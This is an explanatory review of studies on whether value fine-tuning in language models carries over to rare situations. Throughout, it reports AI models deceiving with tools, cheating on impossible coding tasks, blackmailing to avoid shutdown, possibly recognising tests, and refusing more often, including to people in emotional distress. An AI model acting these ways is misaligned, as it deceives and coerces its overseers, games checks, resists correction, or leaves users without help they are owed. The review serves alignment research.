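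On new conversations testing seven of the 15 traits, the trait-trained model scored 0.607 on average and the other model 0.406. A broader test used 53 evaluations that weren't based on the new dataset and covered deception, reward hacking, flattery, mental health and other topics in many formats. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and the mean gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, but the model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

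One evaluation measured whether models used tools deceptively, which the training didn't directly address. The misconduct rate fell from 91% to 68%. The training carried over from chat to tool use, but a 68% rate is still too high to trust a model with an inbox.

The training covered 15 traits and 12 domains, so some overlap with the 53 evaluations is almost inevitable. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test in which the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The resulting model did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Fourteen of these improvements were significant, as was one decline. The table shows four of the results, and higher scores are better in each.

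| Evaluation outside health | Standard training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The first is the most striking, because a conversation about medication doesn't teach a model anything about software tests. If the model cheats less on code after learning to be candid about medicine, it has probably become somewhat more honest in general. But in a separate test of how easily a monitor could catch misconduct, the model trained on all 12 domains cheated on impossible coding tasks about half the time, much like the baseline.

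They also ran the experiment in the other direction, leaving health and science out of the trait conversations. That model still improved on health and mental health evaluations, including some that used criteria written by physicians.

### Why the OpenAI model improved

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations helped simply by exposing the model to difficult situations. They kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait reward significantly improved seven. The gains therefore came from rewarding good behaviour in the situations, not from exposure alone. This fits the earlier evidence that models learn few values from preference pairs when both responses express much the same ones.

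A model can also do better on many alignment tests by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. The researchers therefore compared scores only on questions that both models answered. Scores still rose on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.11 on average. But seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits that the training rewarded directly. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and it was close to zero on tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning.

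This comparison may be too harsh because it excludes every case in which refusing was right, such as when an agent refuses to exploit the compromising emails. But a refusal can let down someone in distress, and the refusal rate on a test of emotional reliance rose from 7% to 40%.

The trait-trained model also scored 4.7 points higher on graduate-level science questions and 7.1 points higher on software engineering, so some of the gains in alignment may come from greater care or ability rather than better values.

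The model may also have become better at noticing tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognise as a test. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of them, but the mean gain was only 3.6 points. Some of the transfer is probably real, and artificial tests probably exaggerate it.

Across 13 OpenAI models and 33 alignment tests, models that did well on one test were only slightly more likely to do well on another. The average correlation between tests was 0.107, which is more than chance would produce. A single disposition towards good behaviour should produce a stronger correlation, so the result suggests a loose collection of tendencies rather than one trait.

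### Advising people and acting alone

The OpenAI experiments show transfer across a wide range of tests, but few of those tests are as similar to the inbox case as Anthropic's tests are. Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training to reduce misbehaviour in their fictional workplace dilemmas. They mostly used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it let them try many datasets quickly, but they say the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning.

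The researchers first had Claude generate scenarios much like the tests. They kept about 10,000 examples in which the AI behaved well and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Even though the training examples were so similar to the tests, the average rate of misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers improved the responses by giving Claude extra instructions while it generated them: to oppose deception, work within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training. The AI did the right thing in both versions of the data, but it put more effort into explaining its ethical reasons in the new one. After training on the new version, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

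The most efficient dataset looked much less like the tests. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice.

| Training data | Who faces the dilemma | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | An AI agent | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | An AI agent | 30 million | 3% |
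| A larger set with ethical reasoning | An AI agent | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice about difficult dilemmas | The user | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data matched the large set of near-test examples with about one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated audit. In one inbox test after this training, the model considered blackmail and rejected it as coercion. It then reasoned that it should comply with the shutdown because the company had approved it through a legitimate process.

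This is probably the best available evidence of transfer to a rare moral situation. The model had to go from chat to using tools, and from someone else's dilemma to its own. But the dilemmas were fairly similar morally: in the advice conversations, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by violating norms or evading oversight, and the AI faced much the same temptation in the tests. So the result supports transfer of a familiar value to an unfamiliar setting, but doesn't show that the model would do well in a conflict that the advice didn't cover.

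As in OpenAI's control experiment, training on the situations alone wasn't enough. Without the step in which Claude revised the users' questions, misbehaviour was 2%, which is within the margin of error. But without the last step, in which Claude rewrote its answer after being given the relevant section of the constitution, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than before training. The rewritten answers may have been better in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

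Kutasov and colleagues also tried choosing training examples by their scores from the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than keeping the examples in which the AI behaved properly. They think the preference model, like Claude itself, was bad at judging how an agent should behave in such situations. If so, more reinforcement learning against that model wouldn't have fixed Claude's behavior. Judging may be easier than achieving in general, as the optimists argue, but that doesn't guarantee that a particular reward model judges well.

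### Adding tools that the model never needs

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning prompts that contained harmful requests or attempts to get around the model's safeguards. They added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions but left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were of no use for the task, and every conversation included a human.

Misbehaviour on the workplace tests fell faster when the training included these altered prompts. The introduction describes the reduction as substantial, but the detailed results call it small but significant, so it is safer to assume the effect was modest. The tools and the new instructions were added together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them helped.

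Even so, the result supports the idea that developers can fill broad gaps by varying a few features of the setting. It also suggests that this can take little effort, since the added tools didn't have to be useful.

### From one value to another

A model might be honest in every setting and still be indifferent to a value that its training left out. Liu and colleagues measured transfer between values by testing each of their single-value models on all 66 values. Only 49 values had enough preference data for training, so the results form a table of 49 rows and 66 columns. Each cell shows how training on one value affected another. For each of four pretrained models, they made one table using direct preference optimisation (DPO) and another using SFT.

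Each test scenario sets two values against each other. In one, a gardener with no time for research wants a single definite answer about whether to prune some roses before a frost. A confident answer would satisfy the request but might express more certainty than the assistant has. Another model scored how closely each response followed each value, and the researchers averaged each value's scores across the scenarios that involved it.

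Suppose a model's average for a value was *a* before training and *a′* afterwards. The generalisation score is

(a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if the model improved, and

(a′ − a) ÷ a if it got worse.

A positive score is the fraction of the possible improvement that the model achieved, and a negative score is the fraction of its original adherence that it lost. If training on honesty raised adherence to fairness from 0.60 to 0.70, the score would be 0.25, because 0.10 is a quarter of the possible improvement of 0.40. If adherence instead fell to 0.45, the score would be −0.25.

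An appendix gives average scores for one case, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model after DPO. The average was 0.33 for the value that each model was trained on and 0.18 for other values. The second figure appears to ignore whether the effects were positive or negative, so training on one value typically moved another about half as much as it moved its target, but not necessarily in the right direction. The worst score was −0.79, which means the model kept only about a fifth of its earlier adherence to that value.

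The tests create some conflict because a model can't fully satisfy both values in a scenario that opposes them. But the researchers tested each value against dozens of others, so direct conflicts with the trained value should account for only a small part of the average. Other studies find side effects from training desirable traits. Liu and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models to be warmer and found that they flattered users more and made substantially more errors.

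This complicates the claim that each example favouring a value can make a model better everywhere. Training a model on one value affects its other values quite strongly, but it could make a neglected value weaker as well as stronger.

### Predicting which values move together

A developer who knew in advance which values would benefit from training on other values could choose training data to help the neglected ones. The simplest way to guess is to compare the values' descriptions. Liu and colleagues used a standard program to convert each description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings got similar lists. They then checked whether values with similar descriptions had more positive generalisation scores. The correlation was 0.05, which means the similarity of descriptions was almost useless for predicting the scores.

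A better method was to compare values by what they lead a model to do. For each value, the researchers had the pretrained model write some responses that followed it and others that opposed it. They recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, and took the average difference between the two sets as the value's direction. When two values had similar directions, training on one was more likely to improve the other. The correlation was 0.45, and the highest that any similarity measure of this kind could reach was about 0.89.

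Descriptions probably fail because values that sound alike can require different behaviour. Of the 66 values, one is to acknowledge uncertainty when information may be outdated, and another is to answer well-established questions without needless hedging. Both concern confidence, but training a model on one might easily make it worse at the other. Comparing the text of example responses, which doesn't require looking inside the model, worked better than comparing descriptions, though not as well as comparing activations.

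The researchers could predict almost nothing about transfer from how similar two values sound. For a rare value, such as concern for horseshoe crabs, a developer would therefore have to measure whether training on a similar-sounding value, such as concern for dogs, helps.

The table of DPO results includes 17 columns for values that had too little public preference data to train on. These are the study's closest match to neglected values, but the paper shows them only in the full heat maps, without a separate average. They may be neglected only in preference data, since people write a lot about some of them elsewhere.

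In the same study, tables from different models trained by the same method were very similar, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.94. Tables from DPO and SFT were less similar, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.69. Much of the evidence on transfer, including the advice experiment, comes from SFT, so it is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what training on preference comparisons would do.

### Training a model in a moral theory

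A model might also learn a whole method for resolving dilemmas. An and Du (2026) tried this in *MoralReason* with three moral theories. Utilitarianism favours whatever produces the most good, deontology is about duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics asks what a person of good character would do. The researchers took 680 ambiguous dilemmas from an existing collection and had Claude Sonnet 4 choose an option according to each theory. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude chose killing under utilitarianism and refusing under the other two theories.

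An and Du then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model on each theory by reinforcement learning. They used 119 dilemmas in which the theories disagreed and held out 50 others. Each copy received a reward for picking the option that Claude had chosen for its theory, and a smaller reward for using words associated with that theory.

The outcome measure divided a total score of 1 among utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics according to how well the model's choices fitted each. The utilitarian share rose from 0.207 to 0.964 with utilitarian training, and the deontological share rose from 0.207 to 0.657 with deontological training. Virtue ethics started at 0.586, and training only lowered its share.

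This shows transfer only to similar dilemmas, since the held-out ones came from the same collection and also offered two options. An and Du reported each model's best score on the held-out dilemmas from any point in training, which makes the results look better than they would be in practice (the deontological model got worse after the halfway point). A model could also have learned to prefer the more drastic option, which would let it get many new dilemmas right without weighing any consequences. In the examples An and Du give, the more drastic action comes second, and Claude chose the second option more often in its utilitarian answers than in its deontological ones.

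The failure with virtue ethics probably has more to do with this experiment than with virtue ethics training in general. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned so far towards virtue ethics that further training had little effect. The labels could also be at fault, because it's hard to say which of two actions a virtuous person would choose in a dilemma chosen for its ambiguity. If the failure did hold generally, it would be awkward for Anthropic, since Claude's constitution relies so much on character and judgment.

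### Training a model to be averse to risk

The last experiment is a harder test of whether a written description of character gives a model a disposition. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to make models averse to gambling with resources. Risk aversion isn't a moral value in itself, but it could make a badly aligned AI safer, because the AI might accept a modest payment for cooperating rather than gamble on seizing power.

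They aimed for a specific degree of caution, in which gaining x dollars has a value of −e^(−x/100). This value rises steeply at first and then levels off. By this formula, a coin flip for $100 is worth about $38, so the model should prefer a guaranteed $40. But it should still choose a 75% chance of $600 over a guaranteed $5, whereas a model that had only learned to avoid risk would take the $5.

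The researchers wrote constitutions of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse". The model then answered 960 open-ended prompts about subjects like personal finance and charity. A frozen copy of the same model, with the constitution in its instructions, calculated how likely it would have been to write each token of those answers. Training moved the first model's probabilities towards the copy's until it behaved more as though the constitution were in its own instructions. This is constitution-based training, but it does not compare responses with each other.

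Dhoot and colleagues excluded from training any prompt that listed two options with numerical probabilities, because the main tests used that format. They compared their models with others trained on the test format, by SFT on 1,000 worked answers or by DPO on 600 pairs. They then changed the test format. Some tests made the decision part of a larger task or required the model to act by calling a tool. Others replaced the numbers with words such as "likely" or removed the list of options.

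On two Qwen models, the best constitution-trained versions made the right choice about 90% and 95% of the time in these altered formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on the test format. When there was no list of options, the format-trained versions often still answered in their training template and staked the whole budget on the gamble, so they had evidently learned a way of answering a certain kind of question. On two Gemma models, however, the format-trained versions did as well as the constitution-trained ones or better. The constitution-trained version of the larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question designed to test its exact degree of risk aversion.

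The Qwen figures are for the best of 12 constitutions, so a developer who had to choose one in advance might do worse. On all four models, constitutions worded as statements about what the model is like worked better than those worded as procedures for particular situations, which fits Anthropic's preference for character over narrow rules. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

Transfer was weaker when the decision concerned other people. In the Gemma models, caution about money carried over strongly to decisions about computing time, but less to decisions about saving lives or another user's money. The training also had the unwanted side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards to later ones.

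### Are the held-out situations rare?

Each of these experiments left something out of fine-tuning, but what it left out may still be common in pretraining text. People have written a lot about allergies, medication and depression. When a model fine-tuned without health conversations gives better health advice, fine-tuning may only have taught it to use knowledge it already had from pretraining. None of the studies counted how often situations like the ones they tested appear in pretraining data.

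The tests also share more with the training than their subjects suggest.

| Experiment | Training method | What changed in the test | What stayed much the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, health only | Reinforcement learning with written criteria | Subject, task and type of failure | The value of honesty |
| Advice about dilemmas | SFT | Chat became tool use, and the AI faced the dilemma | The temptation to break rules for a good end |
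| One value to another | DPO or SFT | The value | Ordinary chat |
| Moral theories | Reinforcement learning with fixed labels | The particular dilemma | The theory and the two-option format |
| Risk aversion | Constitution-based training | The format of the decision | The attitude to risk |

Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test of cheating on code and a test of truthfulness about medicine, though very different on the surface, may both depend on the same tendency to be honest. They regard this as part of their hypothesis, since a few broad traits might account for behaviour on many tests. That is a fair reply if the question is whether values carry over from one subject to another, but it helps less with situations that call for a value or a judgment outside those traits.

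The evidence that training carries over is therefore strongest for familiar values in unfamiliar settings. The advice experiment tested almost exactly this case, and the gains in OpenAI's evaluations of tool use and coding also support this conclusion. Together, these results are strong evidence that fine-tuning can improve a model's behaviour in settings that the fine-tuning data didn't include.

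Only Liu and colleagues come close to testing whether training carries over for values that people seldom discuss, and they found effects in both directions. Nobody in these studies trained a model on kindness to people or pets and then checked how it treated crabs. That experiment would need few resources, and we would learn more about this kind of rarity from it than from another deception benchmark.

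Whether training carries over to unfamiliar conflicts between values is harder to assess. OpenAI's 15 traits include accepting correction and shutdown, and one of its 12 domains is AI research, so the full training probably covered some conflicts over human oversight directly. The corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468, still close to the lowest of the seven traits tested. The evaluations of the health-only run included blackmail by an AI, but blackmail is clearly wrong, so a model could learn to avoid it without getting better at weighing two legitimate considerations against each other.

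Results for common and rare situations need to be compared directly, because an average gain of nine points over many benchmarks could leave the gap between them smaller, unchanged or wider.

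## Whether differences from pretraining survive fine-tuning

Researchers can also test whether fine-tuning makes up for differences in pretraining by changing the pretraining text. They train several models on text that differs only in how many documents describe a certain kind of situation, or in what happens in those documents, and then fine-tune them all in the same way. If fine-tuning fully made up for the differences, the models would end up behaving alike. This method can show that the text causes a difference in behaviour, which counting documents in existing data cannot do.

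The formula for RLHF gives a reason to expect some difference to remain after fine-tuning. If two models gain the same reward margin, the ratio between their odds of behaving well does not change. The difference hardly matters when the margin is large but is still easy to see when the margin is small, so the outcome should depend on how much of the fine-tuning data is relevant to the tested situations.

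### Adding documents about AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* describes the main experiment of this kind. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline on ordinary web text. For another model, they used keywords to remove most documents about AI. For the remaining models, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI always chooses well in the documents for some of these models and always chooses badly in those for the others. In the main versions, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text.

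The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. About two thirds of the scenarios had matching synthetic documents, roughly 2,800 of each kind per scenario. Before post-training, the baseline chose the bad option in 45% of these scenarios, and the model trained on good examples chose it in 9%. On the other scenarios, which came from a textbook and had no matching documents, the figures were 40% and 6%. So the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios, although the textbook covers many of the same risks.

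All the models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table shows how often they chose the bad option in scenarios with matching documents. For the last column, the researchers first told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Change to the pretraining text | Before post-training | After post-training | After, told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
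|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Good examples in the last 9% of training | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Good examples in extra training at the end | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% of training | 67% | 45% | 42% |
| Bad examples in extra training at the end | 74% | 46% | 43% |

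Post-training brought the models closer together but clearly didn't make them behave alike. The rates ranged from 1% to 74% before it and from 9% to 43% in the last column. Before post-training, the odds of a good choice were about eight times as high for the model with good examples throughout as for the baseline. Afterwards, they were about five times as high. This comparison is rough because the prompts before and after post-training differed slightly, but most of the initial advantage seems to have survived.

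The difference probably survived largely because post-training did so little in these scenarios. It lowered the baseline's rate by only about ten points and made all three models with good examples worse. Telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless brought only the one with good examples throughout back to its earlier rate. The researchers blame a mismatch between these scenarios and the safety examples, which dealt mostly with toxic language and misuse. The experiment is good evidence that preference fine-tuning can leave a large difference in situations it barely covers, but it doesn't show how much would remain if the preference pairs had included dilemmas like these.

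The baseline is also a fairly weak model. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, two open models of similar size, chose the bad option only 8% and 13% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Neither was trained on the synthetic documents, but both had far more pretraining text and a fuller post-training pipeline. Adding the documents might lower the rate much less in models like these than it did here, from 34% to 9%.

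The researchers also gave the models a personality test about more ordinary temptations, such as whether to destroy a rival's business as payback. Before post-training, the model pretrained with good examples scored lower than the baseline on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of these differences. This is consistent with fine-tuning making up for pretraining in familiar situations but not in rare ones. But it is weak evidence, because the results were noisy and the documents weren't about revenge or narcissism.

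### Why did the bad examples help?

One result doesn't fit the simple explanation that models imitate the AIs they learn about. The model with bad examples throughout pretraining started worse than the baseline, at 51%, but finished at 21%, well below the baseline's 34%. It also did better on the textbook scenarios.

The researchers suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make it easier for post-training to discourage. Other studies have found something similar with toxic text. But the models that learned from bad examples only near the end of pretraining finished well above the baseline, so the timing would also have to matter. The first model's rate of bad choices had also dropped before post-training, early in the last stage of pretraining, although its share of bad examples hadn't changed. The researchers have no explanation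 for this drop.

They also trained only one model of each kind. The paper's margins of error cover variation in how the questions were worded, but not variation between training runs, so it's hard to tell whether early exposure to bad examples helps.

Removing most text about AI lowered the rate of bad choices after post-training from 34% to 28%, but that model still did much worse than the ones with good examples. A shortage of good examples therefore seems to matter more than an excess of bad ones, at least for these small models. If the same is true of larger models, it complicates Anthropic's view that science fiction contributed to the blackmail in Claude 4.

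### OpenAI's attempt with a stronger model

Results were less encouraging for a much more capable model. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes experiments on a model similar to o4-mini, one of the company's small reasoning models. Midtraining is extra text prediction between the main part of pretraining and post-training. Using the same synthetic documents, the researchers gave one copy of the model 340 million tokens of good examples, a second the same amount of bad examples, and a third neither. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

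On the two-option scenarios from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three copies still ranked in the expected order. All three chose well much more often than the smaller models had, and the gaps between them were smaller.

The differences mostly faded in tests that looked less like the documents. In chat, the copy with good examples and the copy with bad examples scored about the same on all but two tests. The copy with good examples did better in a blackmail scenario, while the copy with bad examples did better on difficult trade-offs involving people's well-being. Both scored at least as well as the copy with no added documents on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind might help by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. In tests where the copies had to act as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

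The pipeline had no safety training and no preference comparisons about values, because OpenAI wanted to isolate the effect of the documents. So if post-training did remove the differences, it was the training in mathematics and coding that removed them. This doesn't show that fine-tuning generally removes what pretraining teaches. Scores on nearly all the chat tests also rose during this reinforcement learning, by more than the documents had changed them.

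Another possible explanation is that what the model learned from the documents never extended to realistic chat and agent tasks, so post-training had little to remove. That would be evidence against document training, but it wouldn't be evidence about how powerful fine-tuning is. The amount of text could also matter, though *Alignment Pretraining* got large effects from 500 million synthetic tokens at the very end of training. But its models were far weaker, and its tests were very similar to the documents.

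### A few contradicting examples

Neither experiment varied the fine-tuning data, so neither shows how much relevant fine-tuning it takes to override a difference from earlier training. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI decides which of five ships to send on a trading run. They trained one copy of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All later training was SFT, in which both copies learned to follow instructions in chat and imitated 8,192 examples of dispatch decisions.

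In the first version of the experiment, the charter and the profit motive always favoured the same ship, so the examples gave no reason to prefer either motive. The researchers then tested the copies on decisions where the motives conflicted. With GLM-4.5-Air, their largest model, the charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit copy chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents largely determined which motive each copy followed.

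For the second version, the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the copy's documents. The charter copy then followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy chose profit only 46% of the time. The 164 examples therefore outweighed training on 190 million tokens of documents. Adding documents had much less effect than changing the examples.

This is roughly what we would expect from the RLHF formula, although the training was SFT. The result also suggests that the large gap in *Alignment Pretraining* might have shrunk a lot if post-training had included even a few hundred relevant dilemmas.

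This partly supports the case for fine-tuning. If a model has picked up bad expectations from its pretraining text, a developer who notices may be able to correct them with little effort. But good expectations are just as easy to lose, and a few careless examples in a large dataset could remove them. Ordinary conversation wouldn't necessarily reveal the loss. The charter copy that had switched to profit was still about as likely as before to endorse the charter in chat and to say it preferred following rules to making money.

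### Rules that fine-tuning left out

Baines and colleagues also ran an experiment that was closer to the question of rare situations. This time every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but the examples covered only five of its seven rules. The researchers compared a model that had learned about all seven rules from documents with one trained on unrelated text.

Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so fine-tuning made up completely for the missing documents. But on the other two rules, adherence was higher with the documents than without them, at 53% versus 19% in GLM-4.5-Air and 37% versus 26% in a 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma. The documents helped less when they only described these two rules and gave no examples of anyone following them.

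Differences from earlier training therefore disappeared where fine-tuning had examples and remained where it had none. This strongly supports the view that coverage matters, and the controls were better than in the investigation of Claude 4. But a charter for an invented shipping company is an unusually hard case for transfer, because nobody could work out the sixth rule from the first five. A model that has learned not to deceive patients, by contrast, may be able to work out that it shouldn't deceive engineers. The result probably applies best to moral knowledge that is partly a matter of convention, such as local norms.

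The kind of fine-tuning also mattered. In a newer Gemma model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the model was trained on the ambiguous examples through SFT. When it learned the same task through reinforcement learning, without reasoning before it answered, the increase was only 8 points, and models with and without the documents mostly chose profit. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. None of these experiments included RLHF, so it is still unknown how preference comparisons would affect such a model.

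### Teaching values from the start

The documents in these experiments were presented in a block or described AIs in situations much like the tests. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) instead spread value training through ordinary text. They took about 10% of a model's pretraining documents, half harmful and half harmless, and had another model insert a first-person comment into each. The comments averaged 53 tokens and responded to the document in light of a written constitution. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model with the comments from the beginning of pretraining, another with the same comments only at the end, and a third with none.

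The models again received identical fine-tuning, on 300,000 conversations. This training also promoted particular values, since another model had written the answers under the same constitution. Even so, the models behaved differently afterwards. The researchers used two-option dilemmas to rank each model's values. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and has to choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available to patients. The model with early comments ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the models with late comments or none favoured learning and creativity. The model with early comments also chose the risky option less often, an improvement not seen in the model with late comments.

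This is useful evidence because the dilemmas involve conflicts between familiar values, and neither the comments nor the conversations targeted them. It shows that SFT on a constitution didn't fully replace earlier exposure to the same values. It doesn't show that the model got better at weighing the two sides of a dilemma. The test counts hiding the fabricated results as deception, so a model that always ranks truthfulness above care will do well on that question without weighing the two values.

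Timing seems to matter for some behaviours and not others. Late comments were enough to improve a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to trick it into helping with something harmful). On the risky dilemmas, the advantage of early comments grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one, which also had five times as much pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, good examples at the very end worked almost as well as good examples throughout. Those documents described situations much like the test, so perhaps a model can learn expected conduct quickly but needs longer to absorb general priorities, though two small studies with different tests aren't enough to establish this.

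Fine-tuning was still necessary. When Minder and colleagues replaced the constitution-based answers with ordinary ones, the benefits of the comments shrank. They interpreted this to mean that pretraining had taught the model to imitate a character with good values, but SFT also had to teach it that the assistant was that character. They didn't use preference fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether it would have strengthened or weakened this connection.

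### Compassion for animals

People rarely train models to care about animals, so animal welfare is a good test case for a neglected value. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) compared two ways of teaching concern for animals to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already been post-trained. They trained one copy on about 3,000 synthetic documents, such as institutional reports, which presented this concern as something that helpful, honest and harmless AIs naturally have, and another copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

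The test had 26 questions on subjects such as farming, urban planning and encounters with fictional species. Another model judged each answer on points such as whether it considered the animals' interests and whether it favoured familiar species. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on ordinary instruction-following examples unrelated to animals.

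| Unrelated examples since the animal training | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

By the end of fine-tuning, the difference was not statistically significant. None of the fine-tuning examples discouraged compassion, so a value may fade just because no fine-tuning example calls for it. That would be a problem for any value developers don't think to include.

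Simple forgetting doesn't explain the table, though. The document copy lost nearly 29 points and then gained a few back, while the other copy improved by 11 points without any further training on animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect this is related to format differences between the animal examples and the later ones. In a separate experiment, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8% on the same test, so the 40.4% for questions and answers may not reflect any added compassion.

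The starting gap isn't a fair comparison of formats either, because the document copy learned from 5.12 million relevant tokens and the other copy from only 0.19 million. This is partly because documents are longer and partly because the second copy trained only on the answers. The same Gemini model also wrote the documents and judged the results. Gemini's documents led to higher scores than Claude's or Grok's, possibly because the judge favoured a style like its own.

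It is puzzling that a few thousand unrelated examples were enough here, when the effect of good examples of AI behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining* survived more than two million SFT conversations. Part of the reason may be that, as Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out, they added documents after post-training, not before. This can't be the whole explanation, because SFT also greatly reduced compassion in models they had trained from the pretrained version of Llama. The amount of text may also matter, since *Alignment Pretraining* used about a thousand times as many synthetic tokens.

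The kind of fine-tuning may matter too. In those models, reinforcement learning against a general-purpose reward model, which is a form of preference fine-tuning, did not reduce compassion the way SFT did. This was one small experiment, and the researchers want to confirm the result with other set-ups. If it holds up, a neglected value may be more likely to survive preference fine-tuning than the SFT that usually comes first.

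The study also found some transfer between values. Training a model on documents about animals made it more compassionate towards humans, who never appeared in the documents, and this effect survived later SFT. For horseshoe crabs, transfer from humans and familiar animals to neglected ones matters more. The fictional species in the test come close to this case, but they account for only a small part of the score.

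### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic has used document training on larger models. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained Claude model on synthetic documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably, then gave it a small amount of general SFT. With a large, carefully made set of documents, the rate of blackmail in their test fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations.

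In *Alignment Pretraining*, cheerful fiction about AI companions had done much less than documents about specific dilemmas. The paper suggests that most of a story's words go to plot and scenery, and that the small models it tested might be unable to generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes choices. Anthropic's stories also narrated why the characters acted as they did and how they handled pressure. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether this detail matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would have helped.

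They also compared documents with chat by turning each document into a user's question and an answer containing the same information, which avoids some of the problems in the animal study. The documents taught the model more facts about the constitution than the chat did, but their advantage was smaller on open-ended questions about values. Models that knew the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so they weren't just memorising it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, which suggests that they didn't fully identify with the character in the documents.

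The persistence test used a smaller Claude model. One version had only general SFT, and three others were trained on constitutional documents before their SFT. All four then had the same reinforcement learning on tasks designed to make them harmless. The versions trained on documents kept their head start, and all of them continued to improve. Two of those versions also had better SFT data, so only the third shows the effect of the documents alone.

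This is closer to the original question than OpenAI's study, because the later training was meant to teach good values. The version without the documents didn't catch up, so that training didn't fully make up for their absence. But Anthropic's tasks for teaching values were mostly chat, while the blackmail test involves an agent with tools. The documents may have kept their advantage because the reinforcement learning didn't cover the situations where they helped. Kutasov and colleagues don't report whether adding such situations would have closed the gap.

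### Do fine-tuned values last?

Developers often train a model further after its values look acceptable, and so do customers who adapt it to their own needs. If this training erased the values the model learned from preference fine-tuning, that fine-tuning would make up only temporarily for moral situations that are rare in pretraining text.

Further training on harmless data doesn't seem to do much damage. *Alignment Pretraining* trained its finished models on another 1.9 million conversations of Python coding and multiple-choice questions. The models kept roughly the same rates of bad choices they had after post-training and didn't show the "elasticity" other researchers have reported, in which models drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. This is a weak test, because post-training had changed the baseline by only ten points, which left little to undo. A better example is the earlier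 study of agents with tools, in which 84% of the gains in safety survived later training for helpfulness.

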